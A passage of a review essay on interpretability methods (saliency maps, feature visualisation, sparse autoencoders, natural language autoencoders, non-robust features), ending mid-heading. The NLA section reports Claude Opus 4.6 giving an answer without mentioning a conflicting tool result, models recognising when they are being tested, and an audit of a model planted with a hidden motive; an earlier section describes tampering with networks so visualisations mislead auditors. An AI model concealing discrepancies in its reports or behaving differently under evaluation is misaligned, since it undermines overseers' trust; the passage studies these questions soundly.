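Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained part of this with geometry. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two labels by the sign of the total. Its gradient is the list of weights z, and the distance from x to the nearest image with the other label is

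ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. For a given image, the classifier is hardest to fool when its sensitivity map looks like the image. With a two-pixel image (1, 1), weights of (1, 1) give a distance of 1.41, and weights of (1, −0.8) give only 0.16.

In real networks, the relation between robustness and the map's resemblance to the image held only on average. Etmann and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with penalties of different strengths on large gradients. Such penalties also make a network harder to fool. Typical resemblance rose with typical robustness, but on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it eventually levelled off. They warned against equating this resemblance with interpretability. A map that looks like the photograph will seem plausible to most readers, but the geometry alone can produce the likeness.

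Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two classes of images drawn from Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The gradient of the most accurate classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ. Robust training in effect blends Σ with the identity matrix, which they showed can reduce the largest possible angle between the gradient and μ, the direction that separates the class means.

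A two-pixel example shows the drawbacks of robust training. The first pixel averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two pixels are equally good evidence, but a change of 0.2 is enough to reverse the second. The ordinary classifier's gradient points along (1, 10), so the map highlights the second pixel, although the class averages differ mainly in the first. With λ = 1 in the formula for robust training, where smaller values correspond to a stronger attacker, the gradient points along about (1, 0.24), and accuracy falls from about 92% to 85%. The new map accurately describes the new classifier, but it would badly misdescribe the old one, which drew half its evidence from the second pixel.

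In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offered an explanation for deep networks. Realistic images fill only a thin region, called the *data manifold*, of the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image can keep it on the manifold or move it off. They proved that, for very small random noise, a model's gradients lie along the manifold to the extent that the model is relatively insensitive to changes that move images off it.

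They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness training. With little or none, the networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than to changes on it. Moderate robustness training reduced only the off-manifold sensitivity, and the networks' gradients came to resemble those of an image-generating model. Too much robustness training also reduced sensitivity to realistic, on-manifold changes, and the networks became less accurate and their gradients less like the image-generating model's.

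The specks in ordinary gradients may still reflect some changes that occur in photographs. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. If the compression loses a faint predictive pattern, changes to that pattern will count as off the manifold even though real images contain it.

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed in 2021 that ordinary gradients can also be altered arbitrarily without affecting a classifier's loss or accuracy, according to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026). For instance, adding the same function of the image to every label's score changes every score's gradient but none of the probabilities. Robust classifiers resist such manipulation, and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks because their gradients are meaningful.

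These are reasons to deploy a robust model if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. They do not help someone understand an ordinary model already in use, because the readable gradients belong to a different network with different features. Readable gradients also do not mean that the robust network sorts images as people do (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, 2026).

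### Pictures unrelated to ordinary photographs

Feature visualisation can also produce a clear picture that is entirely misleading about how a unit responds to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. One part of the circuit detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. For photographs, the final unit copies a unit that responds to feathers. For synthetic images, it copies one that responds to donuts. Feature visualisation therefore produces a donut for a unit that acts as a feather detector on all real photographs. The same technique also produced a visualisation of the *Mona Lisa*. Manipulating the whole last layer reduced accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

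Geirhos and colleagues also altered visualisations without using a detector. Visualisations drive units to much higher activations than photographs do, so the researchers added units to ResNet50 that activate only at those higher levels. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer then became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter mainly to an auditor who does not trust the developer. The same paper's test of an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant to ordinary use. It compared the activations produced at each layer by photographs of a class and by the visualisation of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation differed from photographs of its own class about as much as photographs of different classes differ from each other. The similarity rose only in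 the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat need not have the texture of a photograph, but this difference extended to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs maximise and minimise a unit's activation is not, in general, enough to predict its response to another input, or even whether that response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns neural networks as a class, so it rules out a general guarantee that such predictions will work, but it does not show that visualisations of typical trained networks are usually misleading. They advise using the pictures to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

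*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) addresses part of the problem. It adjusts the image until activations inside the network have a similar distribution to those from real reference images (such as photographs of the class), instead of maximising the activation. For ResNet50, CLIP correctly identified 66.6% of the *VITAL* images, against 6.7% for a version of the 2017 method and 69.1% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found the *VITAL* images easier to interpret.

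These results mostly measure plausibility. The reference photographs are a strong prior, so a picture built to match them may show what the class looks like and not only what the network uses. Görgün and colleagues try to limit this effect for internal units by weighting activations by their estimated relevance to the unit. VITAL would probably do better on the layer-by-layer comparison, but that would be weak evidence of faithfulness because the method optimises images to match internal activations.

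Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, changed how the program traces a score back to the pixels, without constraining the network or the image. Their method passes part of the signal back through ReLU units that are off, depending on how close each one is to switching on. They altered photographs without ostriches in ten steps towards the label "ostrich", and recognisable necks, eyes and beaks appeared. Ordinary gradients mostly produced noise under the same settings.

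So an ordinary network can yield readable pictures without retraining or an explicit image prior, but the softened backward pass is still an assumption. Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate it as an approximate average over nearby inputs, so it may suppress non-robust features much as SmoothGrad does. Across their main tests, it improved on ordinary gradients in 46 of 60 comparisons and did worse in seven. On ResNet50, however, explanations for different labels had a similarity of 0.212, compared with 0.002 for ordinary gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the classes share visual features. The altered backward pass could also be adding structure of its own, and running it on a network with random weights would help test this.

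## Sparse dictionaries and verbal descriptions of language model activations

Many units in language models respond to unrelated things, much like the image unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. In the usual account, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If fᵢ is the strength of feature i on some input and wᵢ is its direction, the layer's activations are

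h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A layer with m units can have only m directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions overlap, so measuring one feature also partly measures others. This does little harm if features are rare. Two features can even share a single number, one raising it and the other lowering it, as long as they seldom occur together.

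Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover the separate features. An encoder turns the activations h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a dictionary entry, a direction that may correspond to a feature. An entry together with its number in z is a *latent*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the latents:

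‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

This formula doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or another language model has to name each latent by looking at the passages that activate it most. If those passages have nothing visible in common, the model being studied may have an unfamiliar concept, or the SAE may have divided the activations incorrectly.

### What the penalty discards

Suppose the activations contain one feature of strength s, and the dictionary has exactly the right entry for it, with length 1. For a latent value z, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at z = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a latent value of 0.9, while a feature of strength 0.08 gets zero. The weak feature is missing from the explanation, even though it is real and the dictionary has an entry for it.

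Some newer SAEs avoid the shrinkage by keeping only the k largest latents or by giving each latent a threshold, but they still discard weak activity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses these designs assumes that a feature's activity is rarely both small and important. They use SAEs to argue that no tool can be free of theory, even one that learns its dictionary without human labels. Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations, so researchers need some assumption to choose between them, and the useful question is whether that assumption suits the model.

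The penalty can also merge features that occur together. Every token "short" starts with S. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that 20% of tokens start with S but are not "short", and 5% are "short". A dictionary with entries w₁ and w₂ needs two latents for "short", so the average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. Now replace the second entry with w₁ + w₂, and switch the first latent off whenever the token is "short". The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to 0.25. (If entries must have length 1, it falls to 0.27.)

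The first latent now responds to words that start with S, except "short". If it had a few dozen more exceptions, it would look like a category that no person would invent, even though the model has the ordinary category of words that start with S.

### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect *absorption* and found it in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, one latent seems to detect words that start with S. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word, but another latent that responds to variants of "short" does. Compared with the first latent, the second points about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction that a probe found, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes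 a similar amount along that direction.

Switching off the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the latent's "starts with S" component. The odd exception was therefore an artifact of the method. Absorption rates reached about 35% in some SAEs and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Chanin and colleagues think their measure underestimates absorption, but they set its thresholds by hand. They tested only first-letter spelling, so the rate for other concepts is unknown.

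In *splitting*, several latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. This can be harmless, as when Chanin and colleagues found separate, easily named latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". But splitting can also happen when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues generated data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. Over a wide range of penalties, a randomly built dictionary with 1,000 latents still had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

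Makelov and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents which of two positions a name occupies in a sentence. At least ten latents each captured part of this simple distinction, responding to a small set of prompts with no evident common meaning. Someone reading these latents one at a time might well conclude that the model sorts prompts by some inhuman principle. *C²R* (2026) penalizes redundant latents to try to reduce both problems, which adds another assumption about how a model should divide up its concepts.

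### Dictionary size and random seed

If SAEs recovered a model's own units, a larger dictionary should add new latents and leave the old ones intact. Leask and colleagues found that this was only partly true. Adding unmatched latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one cut the smaller one's error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. But the latents in large dictionaries could also be split into other latents. A second SAE, trained on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own latents per entry. In similar work that Chanin and colleagues cite, an "Einstein" latent was split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

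The penalty encourages such combinations because it can be lower for one active latent than for three. However, the analysis with the second SAE covered only the dictionary and included no interventions on GPT-2, so it could not show whether the model treats Einstein as one unit or several.

Dictionaries that are too small cause the opposite error and merge features that tend to occur together. Shi and colleagues caution that the model itself may have merged these features, in which case the SAE's strange mixture is correct.

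Retraining with a different random seed is another check. When Leask and colleagues trained two small GPT-2 dictionaries from different seeds, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappear across training runs carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents had weak effects and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but as a group they occupied a similar subspace in each run. An odd latent that vanishes on retraining is therefore a poor candidate for a concept of the model's own, though its group may still carry real information that the SAE divides differently each time.

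### What the dictionary leaves out

SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, and researchers call the missing part "dark matter". For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the formula 0.186 + 2.708n^(−0.317), where n is the number of dictionary entries. The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 entries, 22% for a million, and 18.6% for an infinitely large dictionary, although the last figure extrapolates well beyond the dictionaries they tested.

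The missing part is not all random, since Engels and colleagues could partly predict it from the original activations with a linear formula. They could predict its size even better. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. Predictability alone doesn't make the missing part interpretable. Some of it may consist of features that don't fit the SAE's assumptions, and some may be noise in the activations or errors by the SAE.

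A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the SAE has captured what matters, either. Gurnee and colleagues split concept directions in a language model into a small part, linked to words the model was likely to produce, and a large remainder. The small part typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, so an SAE's loss would give it very little weight. Yet swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%.

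Explanations of image classifiers can also leave out a step needed to reproduce the model's output. Concept-based methods, which include SAEs, describe a prediction using a few internal directions ("concepts") and a weight for each. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) found that simple explanations had looked more faithful than they were because researchers' tests used a complicated extra step to turn the concepts back into the model's output. In one case, this step was a separate trained network with about a million parameters. A user who sees only the concepts and weights can't carry out that step.

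Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, replaces the step with a weighted sum. If cₖ is how strongly concept k is present and αᵢₖ is its weight for label i, the predicted score for that label is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cₖ

SURF compares these predictions with the model's scores for every label, not just the top one. As a check, Kumar and Ahuja scored a perfect explanation, the same explanation with random weights, and one with both random weights and random concepts. The test with the trained network matched the model's top label 9% of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6% for the completely random one. Another earlier test ignored the weights, so it gave a perfect score even when they were random. SURF's errors rose with each added level of randomness.

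They then scored seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per label. One method, ICE, matched the model's top label 98.9% of the time but put 63% of the probability on the wrong labels. An SAE did best, misplacing 19.5%. Three methods, including ICE, could fully account for the model's scores only by adding an uninterpretable remainder, which they could not show to users.

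SURF has the same form as the model's final layer, so it necessarily gives the perfect explanation a perfect score. It also works only on that layer, and its figures are weak evidence about SAEs in the middle of a language model. But the comparison shows that a short, readable list of concepts can omit much of what determines the output.

### Latents that are active too often

Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, although the tool is designed for sparse activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) associated solutions with many of these *dense* latents with "noticeably less interpretable features". Other researchers added penalties to remove them, which made setting aside latents that nobody can label part of the tool.

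Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training creates dense latents. They took an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they deleted the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, dense latents appeared again. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations. This experiment can't show that the model uses it, because a pattern that the architecture adds to nearly every token might pass the same test.

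Their other experiments found that some of the dense latents have a function in the model. Several track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant almost everywhere. Another group lies in directions that have little direct effect on which word comes next. The latents in this group have top examples that are hard to interpret, and they promote mostly gibberish tokens. But deleting some of these directions changed how spread out the model's predictions were, so they seem to help regulate its confidence. These latents do not represent a topic, so someone looking for one in the examples would not have found it.

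Some dense latents appear to change meaning from text to text. One pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which topic the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it had examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever subject is currently active, which would be an unfamiliar kind of feature that people can still understand.

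Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their title is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover all dense latents, but their results are a good reason not to delete dense latents automatically.

### Circles and curves

SAEs also assume that each feature is a single direction with a strength. Days of the week may not fit this assumption. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, another open model, have planes in their activations where the seven days lie around a circle.

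A sparsity penalty tends to break up such a circle. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with one entry per day can represent each day with one latent of size 1, so the penalty is always 1. A dictionary with entries along the horizontal and vertical axes covers the whole plane with fewer entries, but most days need two latents, and the average penalty is about 1.27. The SAE with the lower penalty has seven latents that are easy to label correctly as "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, but those labels leave out the fact that the days form a circle.

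Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the dictionaries used many more latents to cover a curve than the curve had dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries contained latents for particular decades and others for particular final digits. A latent for one final digit seems arbitrary until a researcher sees that it belongs with the rest. The team could identify the groups of latents for days, colours and temperatures from statistics on which latents were active together, but not from similarity between dictionary entries.

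A model's activations can contain a circle that the model doesn't use. GPT-2 small has a clean circle for the days of the week but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing only the circle's plane had most of the effect of changing the whole layer, which is better evidence that those models use the circle. Prieto and colleagues showed that compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle, so it is unclear whether the circle is one feature or many.

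### Automated labels

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to describe, so language models usually do it. One model reads the passages that activate a latent most and writes a description. Another uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in new text, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score.

A convincing pattern in the top examples is weak evidence, because directions chosen at random produce patterns too. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that scored highest along directions in BERT, an early language model. The readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets for the model's own units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. One unit was confidently described in three incompatible ways, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

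Scoring labels on new text should help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model with parts of each SAE held at or near their random starting values. Labels for these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE was still trained, so the dictionaries were only partly random. In another study, dictionaries with frozen random entries did much worse at controlling a specific behaviour. Still, a high label score can't be evidence that the SAE has found the model's own concepts if random directions score nearly as well.

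### Activations in words

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses prose in place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two additional copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and after training the NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

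This objective does not require readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. For the summaries, they asked Claude what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

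Readability is therefore a prior, as smoothness is in feature visualisation, and it may distort the tool's descriptions. A verbalizer trained on human writing may describe an unfamiliar computation as the most similar human motive, such as suspicion or a wish to deceive.

One of Anthropic's own cases shows how this could mislead a reader. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's text at that point referred to deception. These references appeared only at the answer, not before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive. They then traced the influence of SAE features on the output and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and that a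 feature for "ends in 91" outcompeted one for "ends in 92". A reader who saw only the word "deception" could have inferred a motive that this mechanism doesn't require.

They also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code shared by the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. But a paraphrase of "the model is suspicious" still attributes suspicion to the model, so this check can't detect whether the motive described is misleading.

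Editing the descriptions is a better test. In one experiment, a system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit contained no instruction to give odd numbers, the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the original behaviour was fragile and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

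The most prominent claims are about whether Claude recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that ought to affect its beliefs. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the measured awareness. Pushing the activations towards or away from a direction for "this is a test" raised or lowered the measured awareness in all six evaluations.

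These results show that the descriptions track something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that the model suspects it is being tested. A model could detect that a prompt is formatted like a benchmark without inferring anything about its own situation, and rewriting the prompt would change the format too. The researchers obtained the test direction by comparing prompts that stated the model was being tested with prompts that did not, so the direction could represent either the topic of testing or a belief that a test is happening.

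NLAs also made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, including quotations that did not appear in it. Claims about general themes and claims that recurred across several tokens were more reliable. The researchers could check claims about the input against the text, but they had no similar record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It may also be unable to put some information into words.

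In an audit of a model with a planted hidden motive, an AI investigator with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools. NLAs are therefore useful for finding motives that people can describe. But the researchers planted the motive through documents written in English, so the audit could not show how an NLA handles a computation with no human counterpart. A harder test would be to train a model to follow an artificial rule with no ordinary name, then check whether the NLA described the rule or substituted a familiar motive.

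## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A model may really use a rule that has no ordinary name. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, ordinary image classifiers use many such rules. Their evidence is that networks learned to recognise animals and vehicles from pictures whose labels looked wrong to people.

### What makes a feature useful or robust

In the simplest case there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They rescale it so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. The definition doesn't require that anyone can name the feature. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if it tends to agree with the label:

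E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E means the average over the data. Now suppose an attacker can add a change δ to each image, from a permitted set Δ such as all changes below a certain size. The feature is *γ-robustly useful* if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst permitted change:

E[min_{δ∈Δ} y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful non-robust feature correlates with the correct label (it is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero), but allowed adversarial changes to the input can make that correlation negative (it is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more).

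The two-pixel example from the discussion of adversarial training fits these definitions. One pixel averaged 1 and −1 in the two classes, with a standard deviation of 1. The other, fainter pixel had means and a standard deviation one-tenth as large. After rescaling, both pixels have a usefulness of 0.71. If the attacker can shift a pixel by 0.2, the strong pixel's usefulness falls to 0.57 and the faint pixel's to −0.71. The ordinary training objective doesn't favor the strong pixel, because it rewards only agreement with the label on unattacked images.

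### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained in the ordinary way. For each training image x they picked a target class t, then searched for a nearly identical image that this network would assign to t:

x_adv = argmin L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

L is the network's error when t counts as the right answer. For CIFAR-10 the limit ε was 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, this shifts each colour value by about two of its 256 brightness levels. They labelled the altered image t, so a person would see an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

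In one version they picked each target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so the target for every cat was "deer" and the target for every deer was "dog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
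| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten equal-sized classes. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories grouped into the nine classes are dogs.

The fixed-target result is lower but is stronger evidence, because everything a person can see in those training images supports the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible cats would label new cats as deer and score close to zero on the correct labels. The new network scored 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues tested it against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a deer, it scored only 16.2%. So the network relied on the invisible patterns more often than the visible ones when the two pointed to different labels.

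As a control, they also made the small changes with an adversarially trained network. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so the changes should contain few of them. The new network then scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which means it had learned the visible rule, as a person would have.

The patterns also seem to be predictive beyond a single test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar photographs that other researchers collected later, the networks scored 44% with fixed targets and 55% with random ones.

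The experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on these patterns. The attack strengthens them until the original network changes its classification, so they are probably more prominent in the altered images than in ordinary photographs. A related experiment by Ilyas and colleagues gives some idea of how much classifiers depend on them. They adjusted an unrelated image until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a chosen training image, then gave it that training image's label. The adjusted images mostly contained robust features when the network was adversarially trained, but still looked like the unrelated originals when it was an ordinary one. New networks trained on these two sets reached 85.40% and 87.68% accuracy, respectively, on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. Under a weak attack, their accuracy fell to 48.20% and 0.82%.

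Either kind of feature alone can therefore support most of the network's accuracy. Speckle in a faithful heatmap may mark patterns that the network responds to strongly and that do predict the label, but that doesn't mean the network would fail without them.

### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these results, with replies from the original team, Engstrom and colleagues. Several commenters had run new experiments.

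Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the altered images might contain faint traces of visible features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The attacker can shift it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. If the labels are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but the attack pushes it 0.1 towards each image's label, which makes its average agreement with the labels 0.1. A new network could learn this faint trace and then classify real cats and dogs perfectly. If all the labels are swapped instead, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so the average agreement is −0.9 and the visible feature would lead the network to the wrong answer.

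Goh measured the leakage by training a simple classifier on ten features taken from a robust linear model. With random targets, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, well above chance, and Goh noted that more complex robust features might leak more. With fixed targets, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The objection therefore weakens the random-target result (63.3%) but not the fixed-target result (43.7%), which Goh concluded is plausibly due mostly to non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out leakage.

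In the other comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) asked what non-robust features might look like. Goh studied features that are weighted sums of pixels, on the task of telling trucks from frogs. An attack reduces such a feature's usefulness by a fixed amount. This amount is large if the weights pick out variation that real images hardly show, because a small change is then large by comparison. Fine-grained features had this weakness, but they weren't very useful individually.

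Goh then built useful non-robust features in two ways. An *ensemble* adds up many fragile features that are nearly useless individually. A *containment* mixes a useful, robust feature that people can see with a useless, fragile one. Containments reveal a flaw in the formal definition, which counts them as useful non-robust features even though all their predictive value comes from the visible part. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that containments cannot explain the fixed-target result, because a small attack would flip only the useless part, and a new network would learn to connect the visible part with the wrong label.

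Preetum Nakkiran's comment *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* presented adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful and which also failed to fool other networks. It also presented a dataset on which ordinary networks became vulnerable only if some labels were wrong or the network overfitted. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, but they saw the failure to transfer as support for their account. They had trained five types of network on the fixed-target images, and the types that learned most from those images were also the easiest to fool with attacks designed for the original network. Nakkiran's examples fit this trend because other networks neither learned anything useful from them nor were fooled by them.

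This supports a narrower claim than the original paper's title, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suggests. Some invisible patterns predict the label and others don't, and people may be unable to tell them apart. The appearance of a fine-grained pattern in a heatmap doesn't show which kind it is.

Nakkiran also suggested that the attack might leak only a little useful information into the images. Engstrom and colleagues answered that, if so, the new network should have followed the visible patterns, and it mostly didn't.

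Eric Wallace objected that the new network might simply be learning from the old network's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The old network was trained on correctly labelled images and was then used to choose the altered ones, so correct information could reach the new network indirectly. Wallace showed that networks can learn from wrong labels in other settings too. Engstrom and colleagues discuss a case in which a moderately accurate network labels anything on a green background "frog", including a horse. A new network trained on these labels will associate green with frogs, and so label some real frogs correctly.

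Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this description. The new network cannot be copying the old one's weights, since the experiment also works between different types of network. It can acquire features, but these would not help on untouched photographs unless they also occurred there. I think this reply succeeds, but Wallace's point limits how one should describe the result. The new network could learn to recognise deer from the invisible patterns only because a network trained with correct labels had already found them.

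Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued instead for a broader idea of robustness. They reported that networks can learn to classify images from fine detail alone. This matters for Muzellec and colleagues' conclusion that high frequencies in gradient maps are uninformative, because fine detail in a photograph can predict its label even if the fine detail in a gradient map is mostly a by-product of downsampling.

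### Learners that never see labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter standard of usefulness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a useful feature should both predict labels and help networks that learn in other ways, because even a meaningless sticker can predict a label if somebody adds it to every picture of one class.

They tried three kinds of *self-supervised* learning, in which a network trains on images without labels: matching differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to each trained network's activations and measured its accuracy. They divided this by the same method's accuracy on normal images, and took the lowest ratio across all the methods, including ordinary supervised learning.

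On CIFAR-10, images with robust features scored 0.791, compared with 0.307 for images with non-robust features. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same architecture. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

However, the comparison was uneven. It used the images that Ilyas and colleagues' activation-matching method produces, not the relabelled ones. For the robust set, the method could change the starting picture without limit, so the new class became visible. For the non-robust set, it could make only a tiny change, so the image still showed the unrelated starting picture. Recording a faint pattern barely helps a network fill in patches or remove noise, and without labels, nothing in the training indicates that the pattern matters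 more than the picture. One would therefore expect a low score even if the pattern predicted the class very well.

The gap between learning methods also depended on the attack. Li and colleagues attacked a network trained by matching versions of an image, and its accuracy fell from 78.51% to 70.31%. When they simplified the attack to just push the network's activations away from their original values, accuracy fell to 33.20%.

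Their results still count against the idea that these patterns are basic properties of the images that every capable learner will find. But "shortcut" has an unusual meaning here, because Li and colleagues changed the learner, whereas the usual test is whether a rule fails when the data change. Whether other learners would use a pattern also doesn't affect whether a faithful explanation of this classifier should include it.

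### Superposition as a cause

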